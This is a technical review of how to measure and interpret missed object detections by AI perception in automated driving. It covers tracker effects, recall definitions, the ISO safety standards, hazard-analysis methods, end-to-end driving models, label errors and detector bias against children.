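# Estimating how often AI perception misses objects in automated driving, and what the misses mean for safety

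## What a missed detection is and why its likelihood is hard to state

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using data from its cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). A perception component turns this data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of road users with their positions and speeds. The main part of this component is an object detector, which engineers now build by machine learning. They train a model on many labelled examples of cars and pedestrians, because nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A missed detection, also called a false negative or a miss, is a real object that the detector does not report.

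A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them, so anyone who argues that the vehicle is safe has to say how often it misses objects. Engineers can most easily measure how a detector performs on images, but the public cares about crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. One is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no step that leads from the percentage to the crash rate.

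### One stopped car

Suppose that a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h comes up behind a car that has stopped in its lane. The lidar sweeps the scene ten times a second, and each sweep, together with the detector's output for it, makes one frame. Difficulties can begin before any software runs, because distance and occlusion limit how much information about an object reaches the sensors (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*). The detector then either draws a box around the stopped car or misses it. The tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object and predicts where the object will be a moment later. The planner reads the tracker's list of objects and commands the brakes to slow the vehicle.

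Salay and colleagues quantify this chain for a lidar detector called PointPillars. Their tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive frames without a detection, so after one miss, or even five in a row, the planner still has the stopped car on its list and the vehicle keeps braking. Even if the tracker loses the car, a short pause in braking need not cause a crash, because the vehicle had been braking gently (at 2.01 m/s²) and can brake harder (up to 2.86 m/s²) once it detects the car again.

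Using physical analysis and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a collision follows if braking pauses for more than 0.48 seconds. In that case the pause starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and the vehicle accelerates at 3.02 m/s² during the pause because it treats the road as clear. A vehicle that brakes gently from 40 km/h, aiming to stop four metres short of the car, is doing about 7.9 m/s at that point. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration it is doing about 9.4 m/s and has 15.5 metres left, and even with the hardest braking it needs 15.4 metres to stop. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker bridges another nine, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames before a collision can follow.

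Whether misses cause harm also depends on how they are grouped, how far away the object is, and how long the tracker retains it. In the same system, two separate runs of nine misses, 18 in all, do no harm because the tracker bridges each run. Fourteen misses in a row that began 60 metres away would also do no harm, because the vehicle would cover less than 16 metres in that time and would not yet have needed to brake. With the same detector but a tracker that dropped objects after three frames, eight misses would be enough to cause harm.

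A miss is safety-relevant if it would change the vehicle's decision in a way that could cause a collision, and nobody can identify such a miss by examining the detector alone. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concludes more generally that safety is a property of the whole vehicle and that a perception system can at best be reliable.

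### Counting misses

Testers can't count misses from the detector's output alone, because a missed object leaves no entry there. They compare the output with a reference truth, typically boxes that human annotators have drawn around every object in a recording. Software pairs each detection with a nearby reference box and rejects pairs that fit badly. Hoss and colleagues give two common limits: the centres may be at most two metres apart, or the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. What counts as a miss therefore depends on the limit that testers choose. Under the first limit, a detector that places the stopped car two and a half metres from its true position has missed it, although the planner might well have braked in time.

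Once the pairing is done, the standard measure is recall:

recall = objects detected ÷ (objects detected + objects missed)

The miss rate is one minus recall, and both depend on the detector and its confidence threshold. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and its users choose the threshold above which they accept a candidate as real. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that lowering this threshold reduces missed objects but increases false detections.

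The miss rate also depends on what it is a share of, as an invented example may help show. A vehicle records 20 seconds of driving, or 200 frames. Two stopped cars are in view throughout the first ten seconds and two others throughout the second ten. Annotators draw one box per car in each frame, for a total of 400. The recording contains four encounters, each a continuous approach to one object. The detector misses 40 of the 400 boxes, never two in the same frame. In case A, it misses one car in 16 consecutive frames, misses two others 12 times each at scattered points, and never misses the fourth. In case B, it misses each car ten times, and all the misses are isolated.

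| What is counted | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (each car counted afresh in every frame) | 40 of 400, or 10% | 40 of 400, or 10% |
| Frames with at least one miss | 40 of 200, or 20% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Encounters with at least one miss | 3 of 4, or 75% | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| Encounters with 14 or more misses in a row | 1 of 4, or 25% | 0 of 4, or 0% |

All of these are correct miss rates for the same recording. The first two do not distinguish case A from case B, and the third makes case B look worse, although the vehicle might have hit something in case A. Only the last row reflects that risk, and stating it requires knowing beforehand how the tracker and the brakes behave.

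Some measures do follow an object over time. Hoss and colleagues describe one that counts an object as "mostly tracked" if the system follows it for more than 80% of its time in view. Applied to the detector's output in the example, this measure would count all four cars as mostly tracked in both cases, including the one that the detector lost for 1.6 seconds.

### The standards and their vocabulary

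Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape these arguments for road vehicles.

ISO 26262, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed circuit or a software bug. It assigns functions an integrity level from ASIL A to D, or a rating of "quality management" (QM) where no level applies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) cautions that an AI component rated QM can still be dangerous.

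When a detector misses a car against a low sun, usually every part is working as built but the design is inadequate for the conditions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers this kind of risk, which comes from performance limits or gaps in the specification rather than from faults. Its introduction lists failure to perceive the environment correctly among the causes.

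ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for the AI elements of a vehicle. It sets no detailed requirements for acceptable risk, on the grounds that AI applications differ too widely and change too fast. Instead, it provides principles that each project can use to build its own argument. ISO has already marked it for revision.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to drive. In the stopped-car study, the ODD was daytime driving in a small city in clear summer weather, so the miss rate measured there can't be used to estimate the miss rate in snow.

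A hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's own behaviour creates. In this case, the hazard is closing on a stopped car without braking. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a given failure could cause harm. A vehicle that keeps to empty roads has little exposure to stopped cars, so a poor detector will do less damage there.

A triggering condition is a feature of the scenario that sets off a performance limit. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system on a motorway that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. For missed detections, the trigger might be low sun or a crowd in which people block one another from view.

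Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that ISO 21448 uses "hazardous behaviour" to define both hazard and triggering condition but never defines the phrase itself. They propose starting from harm and working backwards, so that hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This matters for quantification because a probability must refer to a clearly defined event.

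An acceptance criterion is the level of risk below which the vehicle counts as safe enough. It can be a matter of judgement, but it is often a rate, such as accidents per kilometre, that developers can derive from traffic statistics. Proposals for automated vehicles are strict. Among those that Hoss and colleagues review, one would limit safety-critical failures to around one in a billion hours, and another would require perception alone to run for ten million hours between failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour. A detector that runs at ten frames a second and misses something in only one frame per thousand does so 36 times an hour. That is far more often than once in ten million hours, but nearly all of those misses may be of the kind that the tracker compensates for.

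### From a miss to a rate of harm

What connects the two sorts of number is a product of three factors:

harm rate = rate of dangerous situations × probability of a sufficient miss in that situation × probability that the miss leads to harm

A miss is "sufficient" if it lasts long enough, and comes at a bad enough time, to make the vehicle do the wrong thing, as with the 14 frames above. In an invented example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car twice an hour and must brake to avoid a crash. In one approach out of 100,000, the detector misses the car for long enough to matter. Half of those approaches end in a collision, and in the other half the stopped car moves off or the vehicle swerves. The harm rate is 2 × 0.00001 × 0.5 per hour, or one collision in 100,000 hours. The first two factors alone give a sufficient miss every 50,000 hours, which is 200 times as often as the ten-million-hour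 target allows.

In their safety case, Salay and colleagues use the same three factors, which they call exposure, misperception rate and crash rate. A full estimate requires repeating the calculation for every kind of dangerous situation and adding up the results without counting any crash twice.

Tests of a detector can inform only the middle factor, and they measure it directly only if the testers count encounters. The other two factors must come from other sources. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, which concerns a lidar detector, relies on the vehicle manufacturer to supply the frequency of each condition in operation. It also does not draw conclusions about driving scenarios from its results, because tracking, sensor fusion (the merging of data from several sensors) and motion planning lie between the detector and any dangerous behaviour.

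A non-binding annex of ISO 21448 contains a similar product. It starts one step later, from the rate of hazardous behaviour, and multiplies this by the probabilities that the vehicle is in a scenario where the behaviour can hurt someone, that nobody brings the situation under control, and that the outcome is severe. Putze and colleagues raise three objections. First, the later probabilities need to take account of everything earlier in the chain, but the annex's notation omits most of it. For example, the severity of a crash depends on what the vehicle did wrong as well as on the fact that nobody could prevent the crash. Second, the annex treats a single behaviour and a single scenario, although several behaviours and scenarios may lead to the same harm. Third, it assumes that all the factors except the rate of hazardous behaviour are known from field data.

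The last of these objections also applies to the three-factor product. The rate of dangerous situations depends on the vehicle as well as the roads. Putze and colleagues consider ice falling from the roof of a truck in front, and observe that a system will be behind trucks more often if it prefers motorways or works only when following another vehicle. A rate taken from human drivers may therefore not apply to such a system, and a change to its route planning could alter the harm rate even if the detector stayed the same.

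Another difficulty is that people tend to use simple averages for the factors and multiply them as though the events were independent. This is unsafe because misses in successive frames are correlated, since whatever makes an unusual car hard to detect in one frame is generally still there in the next. Misses by different sensors are also correlated, because one cause, such as dense fog, can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. Finally, misses are correlated with dangerous situations, because the rain that hides a stopped car also makes the road slippery.

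## Safety analysis: finding the AI components whose misses matter

A driving system contains many trained models, and a miss rate for one of them is of little use until engineers know which of its errors could injure someone. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, had 28 such models in version 5.0, according to *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*. They recognise traffic lights, find lane markings, detect obstacles and predict where other road users will go. Analysts first identify what the whole vehicle could do that would injure people, then work back to the components that could cause it.

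### Rating the hazard

Under ISO 26262, this work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts list the ways a vehicle function can go wrong and pair each with a driving situation, such as a failure to brake with a stopped car ahead. They then rate each pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure is the probability of being in the situation, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally prevent the harm) to C3 (they can hardly prevent it, or can't at all).

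A lookup table turns the three ratings into an integrity level. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm reproduce it in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, and its entries follow a simple sum. If none of the ratings is zero, add the three numbers: 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For hazards of severity S2 the table reads:

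| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| E2 | QM | QM | A |
| E3 | QM | A | B |
| E4 | A | B | C |

Unintended airbag deployment is an example of an ASIL D risk, and the failure of both rear lights is an ASIL A risk.

A HARA produces safety goals, such as "the vehicle shall not fail to brake for a stationary vehicle", and gives each one a rating. It doesn't name components or include failure rates in the ratings. In the three-factor product for the harm rate, exposure corresponds to the first factor and controllability to part of the third, but nothing in the rating corresponds to the probability of a sufficient miss. The ratings are also classes, so multiplying them doesn't give collisions per hour. Because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, a HARA can also omit cases where a detector works exactly as built and still misses the car.

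### Tracing the hazard to a component

Many analysts draw a fault tree to get from a safety goal to a component. They put the unwanted event at the top and ask what could cause it, then ask the same of each answer until they reach causes an engineer can act on. In the stopped-car example, the top event is that the vehicle fails to brake. This could happen because the brakes fail, the planner chooses wrongly, or the planner's object list lacks the car. In a vehicle with two independent detectors, the list lacks the car only if the lidar detector and the camera detector both miss it.

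Where analysts have probabilities for the individual causes, they can also use the tree to calculate the overall probability of failure. They add the probabilities of rare alternative causes and multiply those of causes that must occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that each detector misses the car for too long in one approach out of 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities implies that both detectors do so in one approach out of a million. But if dense fog blinds both sensors in one approach out of 10,000, the true rate is at least 100 times higher than the calculated one. Analysts can correct this by adding fog to the tree as a separate cause, but only if they have identified it.

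A conventional fault tree is also poorly suited to describing errors over time. Each node is an event that has either happened or not, but the harmful event in the stopped-car study was a run of 14 misses close to the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) adapt fault trees so that a node can represent a pattern of errors over time.

Cause tree analysis has the same top-down form, and Abbaspour and colleagues use it for hazards that involve no fault. In their example, the branches run from a collision down to a "latent learning problem", a gap in what the model learned. They propose matching each cause at the bottom of the tree to a class of driving scenarios, so testers know where to look for it.

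System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands rather than failures. Analysts draw the system as a control loop in which a controller issues commands and receives feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. Applied to the stopped car, the four standard answers pick out different kinds of miss:

- **The controller never gives the command.** It does not brake because the detector never reported the car.
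- **It gives a wrong command.** It accelerates because the car has vanished from the object list.
- **It gives the command at the wrong time.** It brakes too late because the detector found the car only at close range.
- **It gives the command for the wrong duration.** It stops braking too soon because the detector lost the car halfway through the approach.

For each unsafe command, analysts look for scenarios that could cause it and turn these into requirements. An STPA can therefore find hazards that arise even when every part does what its designers specified. But it gives no probabilities, and its results depend on how much detail the analysts include in the control loop. If they draw a whole trained model as one box, they will not find out which part of it missed the car.

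In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rate STPA as strong at finding hazards that involve no fault, but costly and slow. They rate fault trees as weak at finding such hazards, but cheap. These ratings are their own judgement, in a paper that proposes an extension of STPA, but they are consistent with the reasons above. In practice the two methods can be used together, with an STPA finding the unsafe command and a fault tree then setting out the combinations of causes behind it.

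### A hazard in a component rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a QM rating does not exempt an AI perception component from further safety analysis, though teams often assume it does, because of how ISO 21448 screens hazards. Under that standard, assessors must examine the residual risk, meaning the risk left after existing measures, if severity and controllability are above zero. Exposure is not part of this screen, but assessors consider it later when they compare the risk with an acceptance criterion.

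The paper sometimes requires both severity and controllability to be above zero, and sometimes only one of them. Requiring both makes more sense, because a hazard that can injure nobody, or that people can generally control, needs no further work. The paper's worked table also requires both. The ISO 26262 table gives QM for 18 of its 36 combinations of non-zero ratings, and under either reading all 18 meet the ISO 21448 condition for further work.

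The example is a Level 2 driving feature that steers the vehicle on motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise throughout. Suppose the vehicle is on a similar-looking road beside a motorway, outside the feature's ODD, and the perception software places it on the motorway. The vehicle offers the feature and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the vehicle leaves its lane and hits something.

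The Qualcomm team's HARA gives this ratings of S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and result in QM. The team adds that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. Even with a QM rating, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk, because S and C are both above zero. To show what would follow, the team assumes that this risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so the example does not establish how dangerous the feature is.

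The C2 rating is also open to dispute. A C3 rating would make the hazard ASIL A. The paper notes that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, and that a driver with both hands off the wheel has less chance of correcting the steering. An analyst who took this fully into account might choose C3, and ISO 26262 alone would then have caught the problem. The argument for a separate SOTIF analysis is stronger for hazards that stay at QM even when rated carefully.

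### The derived requirements and the risk target

Abbaspour and colleagues also derive requirements for the AI module that decides whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. They start with a general requirement that the system use diverse sensing to establish its location, then refine it. For robustness, accuracy must fall by less than 1% when GPS positions are off by five metres. For reliability, at least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation. For fairness, accuracy must differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. From safety analysis, they add a confidence score, computed at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and slow down.

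The two halves of the reliability requirement, 99% accuracy and at most one error in ten hours, agree only if the module makes about 100 classifications in that time, perhaps one for each stretch of road. At five outputs a second, it produces 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, or one every 20 seconds. The paper does not define what counts as a classification, and the choice changes the permitted error rate by a factor of 1,800.

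The paper mentions a risk target only in its discussion, where it gives the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a million kilometres takes 10,000 hours, and the reliability requirement would permit 1,000 false classifications in that time. The target is therefore met only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. That may be plausible, since many errors will occur far from any misleading road, some will wrongly withhold the feature, and drivers will often notice when something is wrong. But the paper doesn't estimate any of these effects. If leaving the ODD with the feature switched on is itself an undesired event, as the paper's mention of "unsafe exits" suggests, far fewer errors would be harmless.

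The paper states both the requirements and the target but doesn't derive one from the other. Instead, it proposes a loop in which testers measure how well the module meets each requirement, estimate the resulting risk and compare it with the target. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This could work, but testers have to work out for themselves how to estimate risk from measured errors, which is the hardest step. The paper presents its list as a proof of concept, and it would be wrong to cite 99% as an accuracy shown to be safe.

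### From a wrong location to a missed object

The main error in the Qualcomm example is a false positive, since the module reports that the vehicle is inside its ODD when it is not, but much of the reasoning also applies to missed objects. Suppose a Level 2 system misses a stopped car. If analysts count on the driver to brake, they may well rate the hazard QM. However, the collision could injure people and drivers do not always react in time, so the hazard still qualifies for analysis under ISO 21448. A cause tree could trace the collision to a shortage of stopped vehicles in the training data. The counterpart to the fairness requirement would be a limit on how much miss rates may differ between conditions such as day and night.

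The remedy works less well for missed objects. A module that cannot determine its location reliably can withhold the feature, and the driver keeps steering. But a vehicle that braked whenever it might have missed an object would be useless, and perhaps dangerous to the traffic behind it. The Qualcomm module also continuously produces a confidence score, and a drop in that score can trigger an alert. A missed object does not appear in the detector's output, so it has no score to monitor.

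Requirements for missed objects need careful wording for the same reason. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) translates "identify a pedestrian" into terms that suit a model by requiring, for example, that every bounding box the model produces be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. If this were the only requirement, a detector that drew no boxes would satisfy it. The guidance also warns of a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the requirements they can write for it.

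*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses a form of requirement that is more useful for misses. Neither a single sensor nor the whole perception system may fail to detect an object for longer than a set time. For the stopped car, the limit would have to be below 1.4 seconds, which is how long the 14 harmful misses last. The requirement should apply to an encounter, and a limit set this way makes it do so.

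### When ISO/PAS 8800 applies

The AI standard ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to its introduction, the guidance is relevant wherever developers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to the AI. The AI may perform the function itself, as a pedestrian detector does, or serve as a safety mechanism, such as a second network that checks the first. The standard also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

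ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF). A team that stops at a QM rating assigns no safety requirement to the detector, so it has no reason to apply ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore put the SOTIF analysis first. They hold that if this analysis finds a hazard to which an AI component contributes, the team must follow ISO/PAS 8800 for that component.

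Such a team would still have to work out its own target error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes these rates have already been derived from the vehicle's risk target, but that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may stop supervising but must take over on request. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), practitioners also described difficulty in breaking requirements down and quantifying quality. Aviation has minimum performance standards for particular functions, but they offer no ready model because they do not consider machine learning, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out.

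In February 2026, ISO decided to revise the document. In June it began work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and on another about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. In October it registered the first two parts of a full international standard, one for definitions and one for general requirements. The general requirements are meant to be independent of the AI technology and the application, and later parts will refine them for methods such as machine learning. The general part is therefore unlikely to set a maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors.

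### Apollo on a Dutch motorway

Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, carried out this kind of analysis on the perception system of the Apollo 7.0 software, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270 in the Netherlands. Their published data, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), show the full path from hazard to component. They described the ODD, performed a HARA and obtained safety goals with risk levels. They then used fault trees to translate these into goals for individual components. Finally, they turned the component goals into safety requirements, with one list for traditional software and another for machine learning.

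They arrived at 58 requirements and searched Apollo's design for choices that would meet each one, recording where they had looked and the reason for each verdict. The design fulfilled 38. Developers can use that result to see where to work next, but the proportion doesn't measure risk, since one unmet requirement may matter more than ten others. Assessing the design also can't establish how often a detector fails. For instance, a design may include a tracker to bridge short gaps in detection, but the tracker may not bridge enough of them.

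In simulations of Apollo, such gaps can lead to collisions. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a test in which Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took account of them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as though nobody were there. When it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. A time limit calculated for the stopped-car system could not be used to judge how long a gap Apollo can tolerate.

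In the same tests, Apollo failed to reach its destination in four cases, partly because it missed the pedestrian until close range, after it had chosen its path. It slowed down in time but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting for them to pass, and in one case it hit the pavement. A fault tree with only "collision with pedestrian" at the top would leave out these outcomes.

### Driving models that output no object list

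All these methods assume that some component reports objects and can therefore miss them. End-to-end driving models, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions, may not have such a component. Kou and colleagues distinguish two types. A modular model has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but the parts are trained together. A monolithic model turns sensor data directly into commands and may have no object list, in which case nobody can count missed detections by comparing its output with labelled boxes.

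UniSTPA, Kou and colleagues' extension of STPA, is for modular models. It treats each part of the model as a controller, whereas a conventional STPA would treat the whole model as a single component. It also extends the idea of an unsafe command to development, from designing scenes and preparing data through training and verification to deployment. Leaving dark-to-bright tunnel exits out of the simulated scenes, for example, counts as an unsafe action by the development team.

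A case study of a motorway driving feature lists 14 representative unsafe actions. In one, developers train a perception module too poorly for it to detect small obstacles such as debris or lost cargo. The causes given are too few examples in the training data, poor labels and a network ill-suited to small moving targets. The resulting requirements are to build a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standards and to improve the network. Neither requirement limits how often the module may miss an obstacle, and the paper leaves quantitative methods to future work. According to the paper, a conventional STPA would have missed most of the 14 actions, but no separate team carried one out for comparison.

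Even in a modular model, the same miss rate could have different consequences after retraining. When developers train perception and planning together, the planner may learn to compensate for the perception module's usual errors.

Some researchers adapt the safety analysis for models that output actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends hazard analysis to vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to choose driving actions, and uses the SimLingo model as its case. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them. One problem it addresses is latency. A slow model may recognise a pedestrian correctly but respond too late to brake. This would count as a successful detection, but an STPA would list it as a command given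 too late.

*Safe2Drive* (2026) tests the driving directly in 100 simulated scenarios. Of these, 75 involve work zones, 10 involve pedestrians who cross where they should not, and 15 involve pedestrians or other vulnerable road users hidden from view. The tests are closed-loop, meaning the model's commands move the simulated vehicle and the model must then respond to the results. Two end-to-end models responded unsafely when pedestrians stepped out late. The models also ran red lights, even in clear, sunny weather. *Safe2Drive* also looks for cases in which the model could have observed the danger but still acted unsafely.

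Tests like these replace the last two factors of the harm rate with one, the probability that a dangerous situation ends in a collision. This avoids the difficult step of working out whether missed frames lead to a crash, but it requires many trials. If a model passed all ten jaywalking scenarios, and they were a random sample of such situations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

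A tester could also define a miss without an object list, by running the same simulated scene with and without a pedestrian and comparing the model's commands. If the commands stayed the same until it was too late to stop, the model would in effect have missed the pedestrian. However, a model that detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would wait at the kerb could produce the same result. The tester would know that the vehicle was dangerous in that scene, but not whether perception or prediction had failed.

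## Tests on labelled data: measuring the miss rate

When a driving system outputs an object list, testers can compare the list with labelled recordings and count the misses. Hoss and colleagues report that under UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, a manufacturer who claims that its perception performs acceptably must support the claim with at least the false negative (miss) and false positive rates. The standard doesn't prescribe how to run the test, and different test methods can change the measured miss rate several-fold for the same detector.

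### Matching detections to labels

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a common procedure to count missed pedestrians in camera images. The procedure discards detections below a confidence threshold, then compares the rest with the labelled boxes one at a time, starting with the most confident. It measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection whose best IoU is at least 0.5 counts as a match, and any other detections of the same pedestrian count as false alarms. A labelled pedestrian with no match counts as a miss.

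The limit of 0.5 is a convention. The benchmark for KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from German roads, requires 0.7 for cars. For nuScenes, a larger driving dataset, testers instead measure the distance between box centres, usually with a limit of two metres. The choice of limit determines how far out of place a box can be and still count as a detection. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from above, a detected box of the right size that is d metres too far forward has an IoU of (4.5 − d) ÷ (4.5 + d). For an error to the side, 1.8 replaces 4.5 in the formula.

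| Matching rule | Largest error along the car | Largest error to the side |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 1.50 m | 0.60 m |
| IoU of at least 0.7 | 0.79 m | 0.32 m |
| Centres within 2 m | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |

If a detector places the car one metre too far to the left, the result counts as a detection under the nuScenes rule but as a miss under the other two. One metre can determine whether a parked car blocks the lane, so the looser rule hides some errors that matter.

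The confidence threshold has an even larger effect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and recorded the miss rate at four thresholds. Four of the detectors gave these results:

| Detector | All boxes kept | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
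| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

ALFNet misses fewer pedestrians than CSP and MGAN when testers keep every box, but more than either at a confidence threshold of 0.75. Each network scales its confidence scores differently, so applying the same threshold to all of them doesn't give a fair comparison. The miss rates in the first column also don't show how well the networks would perform on the road, because a planner that accepted every candidate box would keep braking for objects that aren't there.

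Testers also decide which labelled objects count. Khoshkdahan and colleagues include only pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. Many pedestrian tests use a "reasonable subset" of people who are at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded. KITTI marks parts of some images as "don't care" regions, where nobody labelled the objects, so misses there don't count.

A minimum pixel height is in effect a distance limit. If a person 1.7 metres tall is 100 pixels tall in the image at 17 metres, they are 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, and a test with a 50-pixel minimum excludes them at any greater distance. A vehicle that brakes as gently as the one in the stopped-car study needs about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the test would exclude some people for whom the vehicle should already be braking. An occlusion rule likewise excludes a child stepping out from between parked cars.

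The miss rate also depends on how testers average it. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all nine in another, its miss rate is 10% when testers pool the pedestrians and 50% when they average the two images' miss rates.

### Missing and misplaced labels

All of this assumes that the labels are correct, and many aren't. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had crowd workers relabel four public datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Over three rounds, workers marked every object they could find. Other workers drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then voted on what each box contained. Experts checked the result by searching a sample of images for visible objects without a label. In 600 KITTI images, the original labels left out 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones left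 out 11.6%. In 500 Cityscapes images, the shares were 11.1% and 3.8%.

The KITTI figure overstates the problem because the experts also counted objects in the "don't care" regions. Under loose rules, KITTI is missing 22,710 labels, or 57.4% of its original number. Only 961 are missing, or 2.4%, if the count is limited to objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the voters largely agreed on. Under the same strict rules, 5.5% of the original boxes are badly placed. Penquitt and colleagues had earlier found a similarly wide range for KITTI's pedestrians in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025). They identified 228 missing pedestrians and 156 inaccurate boxes in 1,497 images, but the estimate of missing pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size and how certain the voters had to be.

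Better labels changed the test results, and on KITTI they changed which detector scored best. Average recall fell from 78.3% to 35.4% for YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, and rose from 50.7% to 61.7% for Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The likely reason is that a detector trained on incomplete labels learns to ignore the objects annotators skipped, and a test with the same kind of labels can't reveal those misses.

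Some label errors can be found without relabelling the data. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) designed a formal language for checking detectors against rules that link one frame to the next, such as that an object must not change class or jump across the scene. When they applied it to the labels of public driving datasets, they found inconsistencies there too.

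A pedestrian whom both the annotators and the detector overlook doesn't count as a miss, so missing labels tend to make a detector look better than it is. Misplaced labels tend to make it look worse, because correct detections then don't match them. Label errors of a few per cent may be tolerable when a detector misses one pedestrian in ten, but at a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the wrong labels would outnumber the real misses by more than a thousand to one. Testers could review every apparent miss by hand to remove the false ones, but they still wouldn't find the people whom both the annotators and the detector had overlooked.

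### Which pedestrians, and in what light

An average miss rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the age and gender of pedestrians in 8,311 images from four datasets and ran eight detectors on them. Two annotators worked independently and labelled only people in the "reasonable subset". On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was 1.19 points between women and men and 0.44 points between darker and lighter skin, although the skin-tone figure is based on 3,513 labels from a single dataset. At night, the detectors missed a larger share of women than of men. Size may explain part of the age gap, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, but that doesn't make the child any safer.

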